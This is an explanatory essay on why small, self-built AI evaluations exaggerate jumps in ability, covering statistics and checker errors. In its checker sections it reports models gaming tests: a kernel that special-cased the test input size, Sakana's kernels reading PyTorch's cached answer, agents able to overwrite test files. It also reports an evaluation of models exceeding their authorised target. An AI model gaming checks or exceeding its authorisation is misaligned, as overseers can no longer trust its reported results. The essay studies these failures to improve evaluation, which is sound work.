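# How small, self-built evaluations produce misleading claims of sudden jumps in AI ability

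## What is a small bespoke evaluation, and what would a step change be?

A bespoke evaluation is a test of an AI model that a person or organisation builds for its own purpose and then reports. A public benchmark, by contrast, is a shared set of tasks with fixed scoring that anyone can run on any model. Many bespoke evaluations are small, ranging from one prompt to a few dozen tasks. Developers and AI companies publish results from them within days, often hours, of a model's release, and sometimes conclude that AI ability has suddenly jumped.

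Suppose a developer maintains the booking software for a chain of dental clinics. She keeps a folder of twelve jobs from her past work, mostly bugs that took her an afternoon to fix and features that a clinic asked for. When a new model comes out, she gives it all twelve, and it solves nine, while the old model solved one. She posts both numbers online and calls the difference a step change.

### The parts of an evaluation

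Her two numbers rest on a decision at each of six points.

| Part | What it is | What the developer decided |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The tasks or questions in the test | Twelve jobs from her own work |
| Test setup | The prompt, tools, software, time and computing budget with which the model runs | A two-line prompt, a copy of her code, a command line, thirty minutes per job |
| Attempts | How many tries the model gets at each item before scoring (the attempt budget) | One |
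| Checker | Whatever decides if an answer counts as a success: a person, a program, a set of tests or another model | The automated tests she already had |
| Score | The rule that turns those verdicts into a number | Jobs solved, out of twelve |
| Report | What she tells other people | The two scores and the names of the models |

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an item a "task", an attempt a "trial" and a checker a "grader". An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools, and it needs surrounding software to do so. The guide points out that anyone who tests an agent tests the model and that software together, so a change in either can change the score.

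Checkers take some ingenuity to write. One item in the researcher Nicholas Carlini's personal benchmark asks for a C program that draws an American flag. His checker runs the program, shows the picture to a second model, asks which flag it is, and searches the reply for "United States" or "USA". Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the checker should confirm that the reservation exists in the database. A checker can also be too rigid. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one test because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the expected one.

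### Three claims from one result

The developer could use her nine out of twelve to support three quite different statements, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

An existence claim, the claim that a model has done something at least once, needs the least evidence. "The new model fixed the bug that double-booked patients" is an example. A single success establishes it, provided that the checker was right and nobody gave the model the answer. The three jobs that the new model failed don't affect it.

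A rate claim says that a model succeeds on a stated share of a stated kind of task, such as "it solves three-quarters of my maintenance jobs". For this kind of claim, the failures count as much as the successes. The developer also has to say what kind of job the twelve stand for, why they are a fair sample of it, and how many tries the model got. Even then, twelve items leave a wide statistical uncertainty around the 75%. Anthropic's guide makes much the same distinction between whether an agent can do a task at all and whether it can still do the task reliably.

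The claim she posted needs still more evidence. A step change is a rise in ability clearly larger than earlier progress would predict for the time elapsed. To show one, she needs two success rates from the same items, setup and checker, and an earlier trend to compare them with. Her two scores differ by 67 percentage points, but they don't establish a trend. Suppose the old model is a year and a half old, and three models released in between would have solved three, five and seven of her jobs. The new model's nine would then continue a steady rise. If each of those three models had solved at most one job, nine would be a real break from earlier progress, at least on these twelve jobs.

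The useful comparison for her 67-point rise is with earlier models on her own twelve jobs, because the pace of improvement depends heavily on the test and on how near its ceiling the models already are. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on SWE-Bench Pro, a public set of 731 programming tasks. At that pace, about seven points a month, a 67-point rise would take a little over nine months. On SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark, the top score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At that pace, one point a month, the same rise would take more than five years.

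An index that pools many benchmarks gives a broader measure. The research institute Epoch AI publishes one. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index, up from 162 for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether a four-point gain is a step change depends, again, on how fast the index had been rising.

The software developer Simon Willison makes all three kinds of claim in one essay, *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026). His existence claim is that two Claude models, given access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, located the source of a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres. He also makes a loose rate claim, that Claude Opus 4.5 got most of his daily coding problems right. The third kind is his claim, based on his own projects, that there were three "inflection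 points" in a year. He couldn't yet decide whether the newest model he used, Claude Fable 5.2, was a fourth inflection point or one more incremental improvement. He compares new models with his memory of working with earlier ones, which is a trend of a sort and more than the dental developer has.

### From a single drawing to a laboratory's suite

Willison also created the best-known small test. For a couple of years he has sent new models the same request: "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG describes a picture in text, so a model that only produces text can still draw. He explained in a talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, that he started after counting 30 significant model releases in six months and finding the usual leaderboards unsatisfying. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) said he chose the task because pelicans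 and bicycles are both hard to draw and pelicans can't ride bicycles. He added that no laboratory would train a model for anything so ridiculous.

The pelican test has every part in the table above. It has one item, and its setup is the bare prompt plus a setting for how long the model reasons. The checker is Willison, who looks at the shape of the frame and the position of the feet. An October 2026 entry in Willison's *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* (2026) records that GPT-6.1 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, took 4 minutes and 11 seconds to draw a good pelican, at a cost of about 11 cents. Willison (2026) called the benchmark "deeply unscientific", and by May he thought it had outlived its usefulness, because a model running on his laptop had drawn a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7.

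Once the pelican test became famous, people suspected that laboratories had begun to train for it. Castillo (2026) tested this in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*. He combined eight animals with six vehicles, had seven models draw each of the 48 combinations three times, and had another model rate the 1,008 pictures from 1 to 5, all for around $80. If laboratories were training for the pelican on a bicycle, it should have scored unusually well, but it ranked 42nd of 48. After he adjusted for the difficulty of each combination, no laboratory's pelicans on bicycles stood out from its other drawings by more than chance would explain. He could have missed a boost smaller than about 0.6 points.

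The pelican drawing is one of several such tests. Within an hour of the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, kuber.studio found the same five requests filling social media, among them a ball bouncing in a rotating box and a copy of the game Minecraft from one prompt. The blog calls these "demo-benchmarks". Anyone can judge the results in seconds, for example by checking whether the bicycle has pedals. *minecraft time with astra* (tegridydev, 2026) gives an unusually full account of one demo-benchmark. The developer asked for a complete Minecraft-style game in a single web page, liked the first result, and kept extending it with further instructions. It took roughly 145 minutes to reach a quality that had taken three to five hours with GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer gives the exact prompt and settings, and says that the timings are rough and the judgement personal.

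Task lists that practitioners maintain for themselves are further along the range. The blog AkitaOnRails (2026) has models build a web application, then checks whether the application runs and whether the model invented parts of the software library it was supposed to use. When newer models hit the ceiling of the first version, the blog made the task harder and warned readers not to compare old scores with new ones. By the fourth version, it was planting real security holes in an application and running nearly forty models on it, which cost more than $4,000 over nine days.

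Laboratories have similar internal suites. Anthropic first tested its coding agent, Claude Code, on narrow behaviours such as concision and file edits, and later added harder ones such as over-engineering. It advises other teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, reasoning that early changes to a product have effects large enough to show in a small sample. Some internal tests appear in launch announcements. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a new evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A company can put far more work into its own test than an individual could, but the test may still be small. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a coding suite with contributions from more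 than 20 open-source maintainers and 40 hours of work per task, and its hardest tier has only 50 tasks.

### Why people build their own

Public benchmarks become saturated, meaning that several models score near the top and the benchmark can no longer separate them. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra listed scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says that new benchmarks for language models now "get created and solved with clockwork regularity".

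Faulty items and leaked answers are harder to spot than saturation, which is visible in the scores. SWE-bench Verified had both flaws. Each of its problems comes from an issue that was reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the issue and the code from before the fix, then writes a change that must pass every hidden test. OpenAI made the Verified version in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. Its scores became a standard part of launch announcements.

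In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to stop too. Its staff had selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and had at least six engineers examine each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was that the hidden tests required a detail the problem never mentioned. For instance, one problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. The faulty problems number 82, or 16% of the full 500. If a model without inside knowledge could solve none of those, its maximum score would be about 84%, and the top score was already 80.9%.

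Some models already knew details of the problems or their fixes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning drew on the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then used a model to probe three others for memorised material. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from a fix. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been exposed to in training. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

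OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but then audited it as well, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and retracted the recommendation. In February it had already asked industry and academia for privately written tests, since a model can't have trained on a problem that nobody has published.

The other reason to build a test is that public benchmarks measure tasks other than the builder's own. ezyang (2025) pointed out that well-known coding benchmarks of the time drew on programming contests, teaching exercises and bug fixes, a small part of what people want from a model. With a personal benchmark, a programmer could spend a few dollars testing each new release and decide whether to switch. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe a related problem for agent developers, who work on the software around a model and see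 a public score move by a few points without knowing why.

A small bespoke evaluation can give quite different results from a public benchmark. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its public index. Fullscript, a health-care software company, built a suite from its own code and compared three Claude models. All three did very well on routine tasks, but they differed in a few hard categories. In one category of four tasks, Opus, the most expensive model, solved two and Haiku, the cheapest, solved none. Sonnet had the best overall results at less than half the cost of Opus, so Fullscript saw no case for paying for Opus on quality alone.

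## How much can a handful of test items show?

The dental developer has already fixed her twelve jobs, so she mainly wants to know how a model will do on the next hundred. Its score of nine out of twelve comes from a small sample, like a poll of a dozen voters. Twelve other jobs of the same kind would probably have produced a different score. The same twelve might also produce a different score on another day, because a model makes random choices as it writes.

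### From a score to a range

Suppose a model has a true success rate p on some kind of task, and each item is an independent draw from that kind. The chance of exactly k successes in n items then follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

A model with a true success rate of 60% gets 8 or more items out of ten right about one time in six, and 4 or fewer about as often. Its score could therefore rise from 4 to 8 between two tests without any improvement in the model.

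An evaluator has the reverse problem, since she knows the score and wants p. The usual answer is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. Clopper and Pearson published an exact version in 1934, based directly on the binomial formula. For a score of 8 out of 10, the lower limit is about 44%, the success rate at which a model would get 8 or more items right only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is about 97%, the rate at which it would get 8 or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. The score could therefore come from a model that fails slightly more often than it succeeds or from one that almost never fails.

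A model that scores zero on a small test may still have a higher success rate than people tend to expect. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives the upper confidence limit on that rate after n independent attempts with no successes as 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 31% for ten items. So an old model that solved none of the ten could still succeed three times in ten on similar items. The limit falls below 5% only after 72 straight failures.

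The developer's intervals are 43% to 95% for the new model and 0.2% to 38% for the old one. They don't overlap, which supports her claim that the new model is better. But they are so wide that they give little support to any claim about how much better it is.

### Comparing two models

If an old model solves 2 of 10 items and a new model solves 7 of 10 different items of the same kind, the score has risen by 50 percentage points. Most people would post that gain.

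Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. Nine of the twenty attempts succeeded. If the two models were equally good, every possible set of nine successes would be equally likely, and there are 167,960 such sets. In 5,860 of them, the old model gets two or fewer successes. Another 5,860 give a gap at least as large in the other direction, so the two-sided p-value is 11,720 / 167,960, or about 0.07. By the common convention, which requires a p-value below 0.05, the 50-point gain isn't statistically significant.

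Giving both models the same ten items allows a different test. Items that both models solve, or both fail, don't show which model is better, so the test uses only the items where their results differ. Suppose the new model solves the old model's two items and five more. If the models were equally good, each of the five differences would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all five going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625. That is the p-value, and with fewer than six differing items it can't fall below 0.05. If the new model had instead gained six items and lost one, for the same score of 7, the p-value would be 0.125.

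This is the exact form of McNemar's test. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, uses it whenever fewer than 25 items changed. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, prefers a less strict variant, the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Five changes in the same direction out of five then give a p-value of 0.031. The same ten items can fall on either side of 0.05 depending on which version is used, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on that threshold. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items.

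The developer's result is stronger evidence. If the new model solved the one job that the old model had solved, it also solved eight that the old model had failed, and the exact p-value is 0.008. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap like that, even with twelve items. The size of the improvement is much less certain. Newcombe's method, treating the two sets of results as separate samples, gives an interval of 28 to 84 points for the difference. On a benchmark where scores rise seven points a month, the low end is four months of ordinary progress and the high end is a year's worth. She therefore has good evidence that the new model is better, but very little evidence about whether the improvement was a step change.

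Even a large test can fail to separate models with close scores. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant after a correction for the 36 possible comparisons. Each of those three gaps was 1.3 points or less. He had only the total scores, and a paired test on the individual answers might have shown some of these gaps to be significant.

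### Why the usual formula fails

Most error bars on AI evaluations come from a shortcut. The central limit theorem says that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, so an analyst can take the observed score s and compute

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the score would vary from one sample to the next. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) made it standard advice for language model developers to report the standard error and the number of questions beside every score. He also recommended comparing two models question by question, since the same questions tend to be hard for both and this comparison cancels out the shared difficulty.

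His advice assumes a large number of questions. With ten, the formula gives a range of 55% to 105% for a score of 8, and a range of zero width for a score of 0 or 10. A model with a true rate of 90% gets all ten items right about 35% of the time, and the formula then returns exactly 100%, which excludes the true rate. Its "95%" interval covers that model's true rate only 65% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, measured this failure by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random, simulated 200 evaluations for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. On the small tests, intervals from the normal formula contained it much less often than their stated confidence level. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results, also fell short, because if a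 model passes all ten items, every resample shows ten passes too. Two methods stayed close to their stated confidence at every size: the Wilson interval, which is an algebraic correction to the normal formula, and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and updates on the results. Both take a line or two of code.

| Score | Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | Wilson | Bayesian | Normal formula |
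|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 0% |
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% | 49% to 94% | 48% to 94% | 55% to 105% |
| 9 of 12 | 43% to 95% | 47% to 91% | 46% to 91% | 51% to 99% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 71% to 87% | 71% to 87% | 72% to 88% |

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval and Fisher's test too cautious, with some justification. For the model with a true rate of 90%, the exact interval on ten items contains the true rate 99% of the time, more than the intended 95%. The Wilson interval contains it 93% of the time. In the simulations in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models and Nested Data* (2026), the Wilson interval's coverage fell as low as 89%, for 11 items and a true rate of 95%, though it usually stayed within 2.5 points of its target. An evaluator who would rather overstate her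 uncertainty than understate it can reasonably keep the exact interval.

The same caution affects the comparison of 2 of 10 with 7 of 10. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.07, while the Bayesian calculation that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives a 98.5% probability that the new model is better. Newcombe's interval for the rise, 7 to 74 points, just excludes zero. The rise is probably real, but it could be only a seventh of the 50 points observed.

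Recommendations for paired comparisons have already changed. In Arawjo's simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items, an older method by Bonett and Price beat the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues in the worst cases and ran much faster. The bootstrap did poorly in both papers. In Arawjo's paired pass-or-fail simulations, no version of it reached its stated confidence level, even with 100 items.

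Miller and his critics disagree less than the titles suggest, because his own calculations show that a test needs many questions. He calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes 969 questions, assuming that chance plays no part in a model's answer to a given question. If chance does play a part and each model answers once, his formula and his illustrative values for that randomness give about 3,900. The same formula and values imply that a ten-question test can reliably detect only differences of around 59 points or more, although the formula is only a rough guide for so few questions.

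Even a correct standard error can mislead readers when it is plotted on a chart. A bar that extends one standard error to each side covers the true value about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume it almost always does. Arawjo's essay *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports such bars in results from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, and bars with no clear explanation in results from Scale AI and Anthropic. The evaluation organisation METR was the only one he found that plotted labelled 95% intervals. For 80 successes in 100, a standard-error bar runs from 76% to 84%, about half the width of the 95% interval. Readers can double the bar to approximate that interval when a test has a hundred items, but with only ten, doubling reproduces the faulty formula.

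### Many attempts on few items

Running each item many times reduces the noise from a model's random choices, but a fiftieth attempt at one bug adds little information about how the model would do on other bugs.

How little depends on how alike the attempts at one item are. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, r, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between items. At r = 0, repeated attempts at one item are no more alike than attempts at different items. At r = 1, every attempt at an item ends the same way, so the second one is worthless. If a test has n attempts in total, with m attempts at each item, it is worth about

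n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent observations. Suppose a laboratory reports 250 attempts, 50 at each of five items, and r is 0.8. The formula gives 250 / (1 + 49 × 0.8) = 250 / 40.2, or about 6. Further attempts would hardly help, because the total can never exceed the number of items divided by r, here 6.25.

Suppose 200 of the 250 attempts succeeded. An analyst who counts them as 250 separate items will report 80%, with a Wilson interval of 75% to 84%. With six effective observations, the result is closer to five successes out of six, for which the exact interval runs from 36% to nearly 100%.

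A value of 0.8 is slightly above the highest that Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They had AI agents answer the same questions up to 64 times and found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that call for reasoning and tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires agents to combine several documents. At 0.3, the 250 attempts would be equivalent to about 16 independent observations, more than at 0.8 but still far fewer than 250.

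They also worked out that, with a fixed number of attempts, adding items should come before repeating them. If items vary five times as much as repeated attempts do, spreading 400 attempts over 100 items gives a standard error 68% lower than spreading them over ten items.

Distinct items can be related too. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, tripled once he allowed for questions that shared a passage. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents that operate software, since tasks within one application share menus and navigation. If half of the dental developer's jobs involve the same calendar code, she has fewer than twelve independent items. Miller's correction for related questions assumes a large sample, and it failed in simulations by Bowyer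 and colleagues when there were few groups. Only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they were supposed to.

Repeated judgments by a model grader also add little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same answer ten times. The ten verdicts gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, so a model that misjudges an answer once will usually misjudge it again.

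If the five items are all that anyone cares about, such as five particular weaknesses in one company's software, 250 attempts still measure the success rate on them quite well. The attempts are weaker evidence when someone generalizes from those five items to a kind of task. This distinction matters for Anthropic's Firefox result for its model Claude Mythos.

### The same test on another day, or in other words

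A model's score on a mathematics competition can vary a lot by chance. The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which developers of reasoning models have used heavily, has 30 questions. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine small models on it 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. A different seed could easily change the number of correct answers by one or two, and each question is worth 3.3 points.

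The paper reports a standard deviation between seeds, the typical distance of a run's score from the average, of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably a spread between runs rather than a standard deviation. If answers are independent, chance alone can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points on 30 questions, and the largest for this exam in the paper's main results, which are averaged over ten seeds, is 8.9. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs of the same model will often differ by more than the improvement claimed for a new training method.

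Several such claims failed when researchers retested the models. Open-RS's developers had further trained a small DeepSeek model to make a set of new models, and reported gains of 10 to 15% on competition tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the models over ten seeds with a common setup, the original scored 28.7% on the 2024 exam and the first Open-RS model scored 28.9%. DeepScaleR, another model trained from the same original, scored 37.0% and was the only one with a robust improvement across the tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise using at least ten seeds for tests this small. Changing the hardware alone moved one model's score by up to 8 points.

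The problem persists with newer models. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 20.4%, 21.7% and 27.1% on another competition test under three seeds, even though each score was an average over eight attempts per question. Averaging over seeds also has a limit, because the test still has only 30 questions however many times the model is run.

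A test's wording is also a choice, though it usually goes unnoticed. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) asked GPT-4, now a very old model, to count how often "mango" appeared in a list of 20 words, each either "mango" or "peach". It was right 48.2% of the time. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, accuracy rose to 76.2%. With the original wording but "airedale" and "aspidistra" in place of the two fruits, accuracy was 29.6%. GPT-4 found the median of 21 numbers 35.9% of the time when they were between 100 and 20,000 with two decimal places, and 62.7% of the time when they were two-digit whole numbers.

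Ball and colleagues ran about 500 trials under each condition, so the ordinary margin of error was around 4 points, far too small to explain swings of 18 to 28 points. That margin was correct for one wording and one type of list, but too small for "counting the words in a list", which is how most people would describe the task. They conclude that the usual margin is only a lower limit on the real one whenever someone generalises beyond the exact prompt.

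Current frontier models may not be this fragile on such simple tasks. The newer evidence comes from small models and is mixed. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) moved the instruction to a different place in the prompt for five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy at classifying short texts fell by 6 to 47 points, while scores on two reasoning tests barely moved. A developer can check how sensitive her own test is by rewording the prompt a few times, which takes few extra runs when she has only twelve items.

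### What an error bar leaves out

These intervals assume that the checker is right and that the items are a fair sample of the task. If either assumption is false, more data will not correct the error. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% and the checker accepts one wrong answer in five. The model will score about 60%. With ten items, the interval is wide enough that it will probably still include 50%. With 1,000 items, it runs from about 57% to 63%, which excludes the true rate and leaves the evaluator confident in a wrong result.

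The choice of items can mislead in the same way. If the dental developer had filled her folder only with jobs that the old model had failed, its score would have been zero before she ran anything, and the exact confidence interval around that zero would reflect how she chose the jobs more than how capable the model was.

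## What happens when the checker accepts wrong answers?

The dental developer's automated tests passed nine of the new model's twelve jobs, but the model may have solved fewer than nine. All the common kinds of checker accept some wrong answers, and different kinds accept different ones.

### How common checkers err

Text matching compares a reply with a stored answer. A checker that requires an exact match rejects correct replies that are worded differently, while one that searches for the stored answer anywhere in the reply can accept wrong ones. Carlini's flag checker, which searches for "United States", would also accept "this is not the flag of the United States". *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse case in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. On a few tasks, the checker searches for a piece of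 text from the database, so an agent can pass by printing the entire database.

Automated tests run the model's code on chosen inputs and miss any error that those inputs don't trigger. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write a fast version of ReLU, an operation that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The test inputs were all between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. GPT-5.5's program checked whether the input was the size used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The program passed and was recorded as running 374 times as fast as the standard code.

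A language model can judge free text that no simple rule could score, but it may accept inadequate answers. Zhu and colleagues found that the model judge in WebArena, a benchmark of agents that use websites, accepted empty replies to tasks whose correct answer is "N/A".

A person who only glances at a program sees just what is on the surface. A Minecraft-style game looks finished in a two-minute clip, even if saved games don't load. The person who posts the clip usually knows which model wrote the game, and may see what they expect to see.

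### From true ability to observed score

Let p be the model's true success rate and f the checker's false-accept rate, the share of wrong answers that it counts as right. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer. Right answers then contribute p to the score. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − p, and the checker accepts a share f of them, so

observed score = p + (1 − p) × f

| True ability | Score if f = 5% | Score if f = 20% | Score if f = 40% |
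|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 21% | 41% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 28% | 46% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 60% | 70% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 92% | 94% |

A model that can solve 10% of the problems will score 28% if the checker accepts one wrong answer in five, and nearly two-thirds of its "successes" will be wrong. The inflation is greatest when ability is lowest, because there are more wrong answers to accept. If the model can solve only 1% of the problems, five in six of its successes will be false even if the checker accepts only 5% of wrong answers. Checker errors are therefore most likely to mislead when the claim is that a model has begun to do something very hard. Repeated attempts increase the risk, since each one is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

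If a checker accepts a constant fraction f of wrong answers, it multiplies every difference between models by 1 − f. This makes progress look smaller, so leniency alone doesn't create a jump. If f is 20% and ability rises from 10% to 50%, for example, the score rises from 28% to 60%, a gain of 32 points instead of 40.

The apparent jump comes when f, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, changes from one model to the next. Suppose an old model's wrong answers mostly crash, and only 5% of them pass. A newer model's wrong answers run cleanly and handle the obvious cases, and 40% of them pass. If both models correctly solve 10% of the problems, the score rises from 14.5% to 46%.

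The dental developer can work out how often her checker would have to accept wrong answers to explain her result. If both models could solve only one job in twelve, her tests would have had to accept eight of the new model's eleven wrong answers, a false-accept rate of 73%. It is hard to believe that tests written for working software would fail that often, unless the model could edit them. A smaller error is quite possible, though, and she can find it by reading the nine accepted solutions. If three turn out to be wrong, her gain falls from 67 percentage points to 42.

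### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 a checker's error produced a claimed gain far larger than 31 points. The Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and repeatedly improve kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them. Sakana said that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). It also claimed up to a fivefold gain over existing CUDA kernels.

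Sakana had tested the system on KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks. The checker ran the PyTorch version of an operation, then the new kernel, and compared their outputs and times. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, written by the benchmark's creators, explains how a kernel could pass without computing anything. PyTorch's answer was still in the chip's memory, and if the kernel's output was assigned the same memory, the checker read that answer and marked the kernel correct. The kernel also recorded a very fast time because it had done no work.

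Within days, a Twitter user called main_horse tested the published kernels and identified the exploit. Lucas Beyer, then a researcher at OpenAI, reported that one kernel listed as 150 times faster was actually three times slower. Sakana admitted that its system had found a memory exploit and other loopholes, and apologized to its readers. It said it had made the checker more robust and promised to revise its paper.

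Sakana had some warning. According to Halfacree, it had already thrown out early results in which the system reused output from a PyTorch run. Six days before the announcement, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) described a KernelBench result that was "way too fast". METR's staff had inspected the result by hand, attributed its speed to the same reuse of memory, and removed it.

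Comparing the results with the hardware's maximum speed would also have exposed the most extreme ones. The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, which takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision used, so the job needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel that appears to finish sooner has skipped some of the work or made the timer give a wrong reading.

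The revised figures are much smaller. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said preliminary results were "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) report in an amended version of *The AI CUDA Engineer* a median speed 1.34 times that of PyTorch across all 250 tasks, and 1.52 times across the 186 where the new kernel was at least as fast. They now thank main_horse and say the exploit affected a small percentage of cases.

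The amended paper still lists gains of 50 times or more for a few operations. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later Sakana paper, gives reason to doubt them. It describes a kernel that multiplies by a diagonal matrix 51 times faster than PyTorch, and explains that the PyTorch code used for comparison was inefficient. On another task, a kernel ran 124 times faster by writing a constant, which was correct because the task's last step always produced the same value. The checker was right to accept both kernels, but the tasks made large speedups too easy to achieve.

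When Sakana's researchers ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks, the average speed was 3.13 times PyTorch's. It fell to 1.49 times after they excluded more than 80 tasks as flawed. This run used newer models, so it doesn't directly correct the results for the February kernels. Most of the exclusions also depend on another fallible checker, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which judged the PyTorch code inefficient. The Stanford lab, repairing the same benchmark, kept some odd-looking operations that METR had filtered out, reasoning that real programs use them. Still, Ha's estimate and both papers point to typical gains well below a factor of two, which would be useful but far below a factor of 10 to 100.

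Kernel results remained fragile with much better models. Zhang and colleagues tested seven in May 2026, giving each model five tries per task and keeping the fastest correct kernel. Under the usual rules, GPT-5.5, the best of them, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. With stricter tests and a fairer baseline, it averaged 0.88 times. Most of the drop came from the baseline, because the usual rules leave a hardware feature turned off that users can turn on with one line of code. On tasks that chain several operations together, turning it on cut GPT-5.5's figure from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the stricter tests lowered it only to 0.85. The stricter tests mattered more on single operations such as ReLU, where they alone cut the figure from 1.37 to 1.17. The models could not revise their kernels after seeing test results, so a system that can might do better.

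### Scores for doing nothing

The flaw in Sakana's checker does not appear to be unusual. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues audited ten widely used agent benchmarks and found that seven had scoring methods that could misjudge an answer. Seven also had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill or fail despite having it.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An impossible request counts as handled if the database is unchanged | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
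| SWE-Lancer, programming jobs | The agent can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% with nothing solved |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers but never the size or memory layout of the input | Share of correct kernels overstated by 31 points |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unvalidated model judge | Performance overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | The checker expects old page layouts on live websites | One agent's score understated by 28 points |

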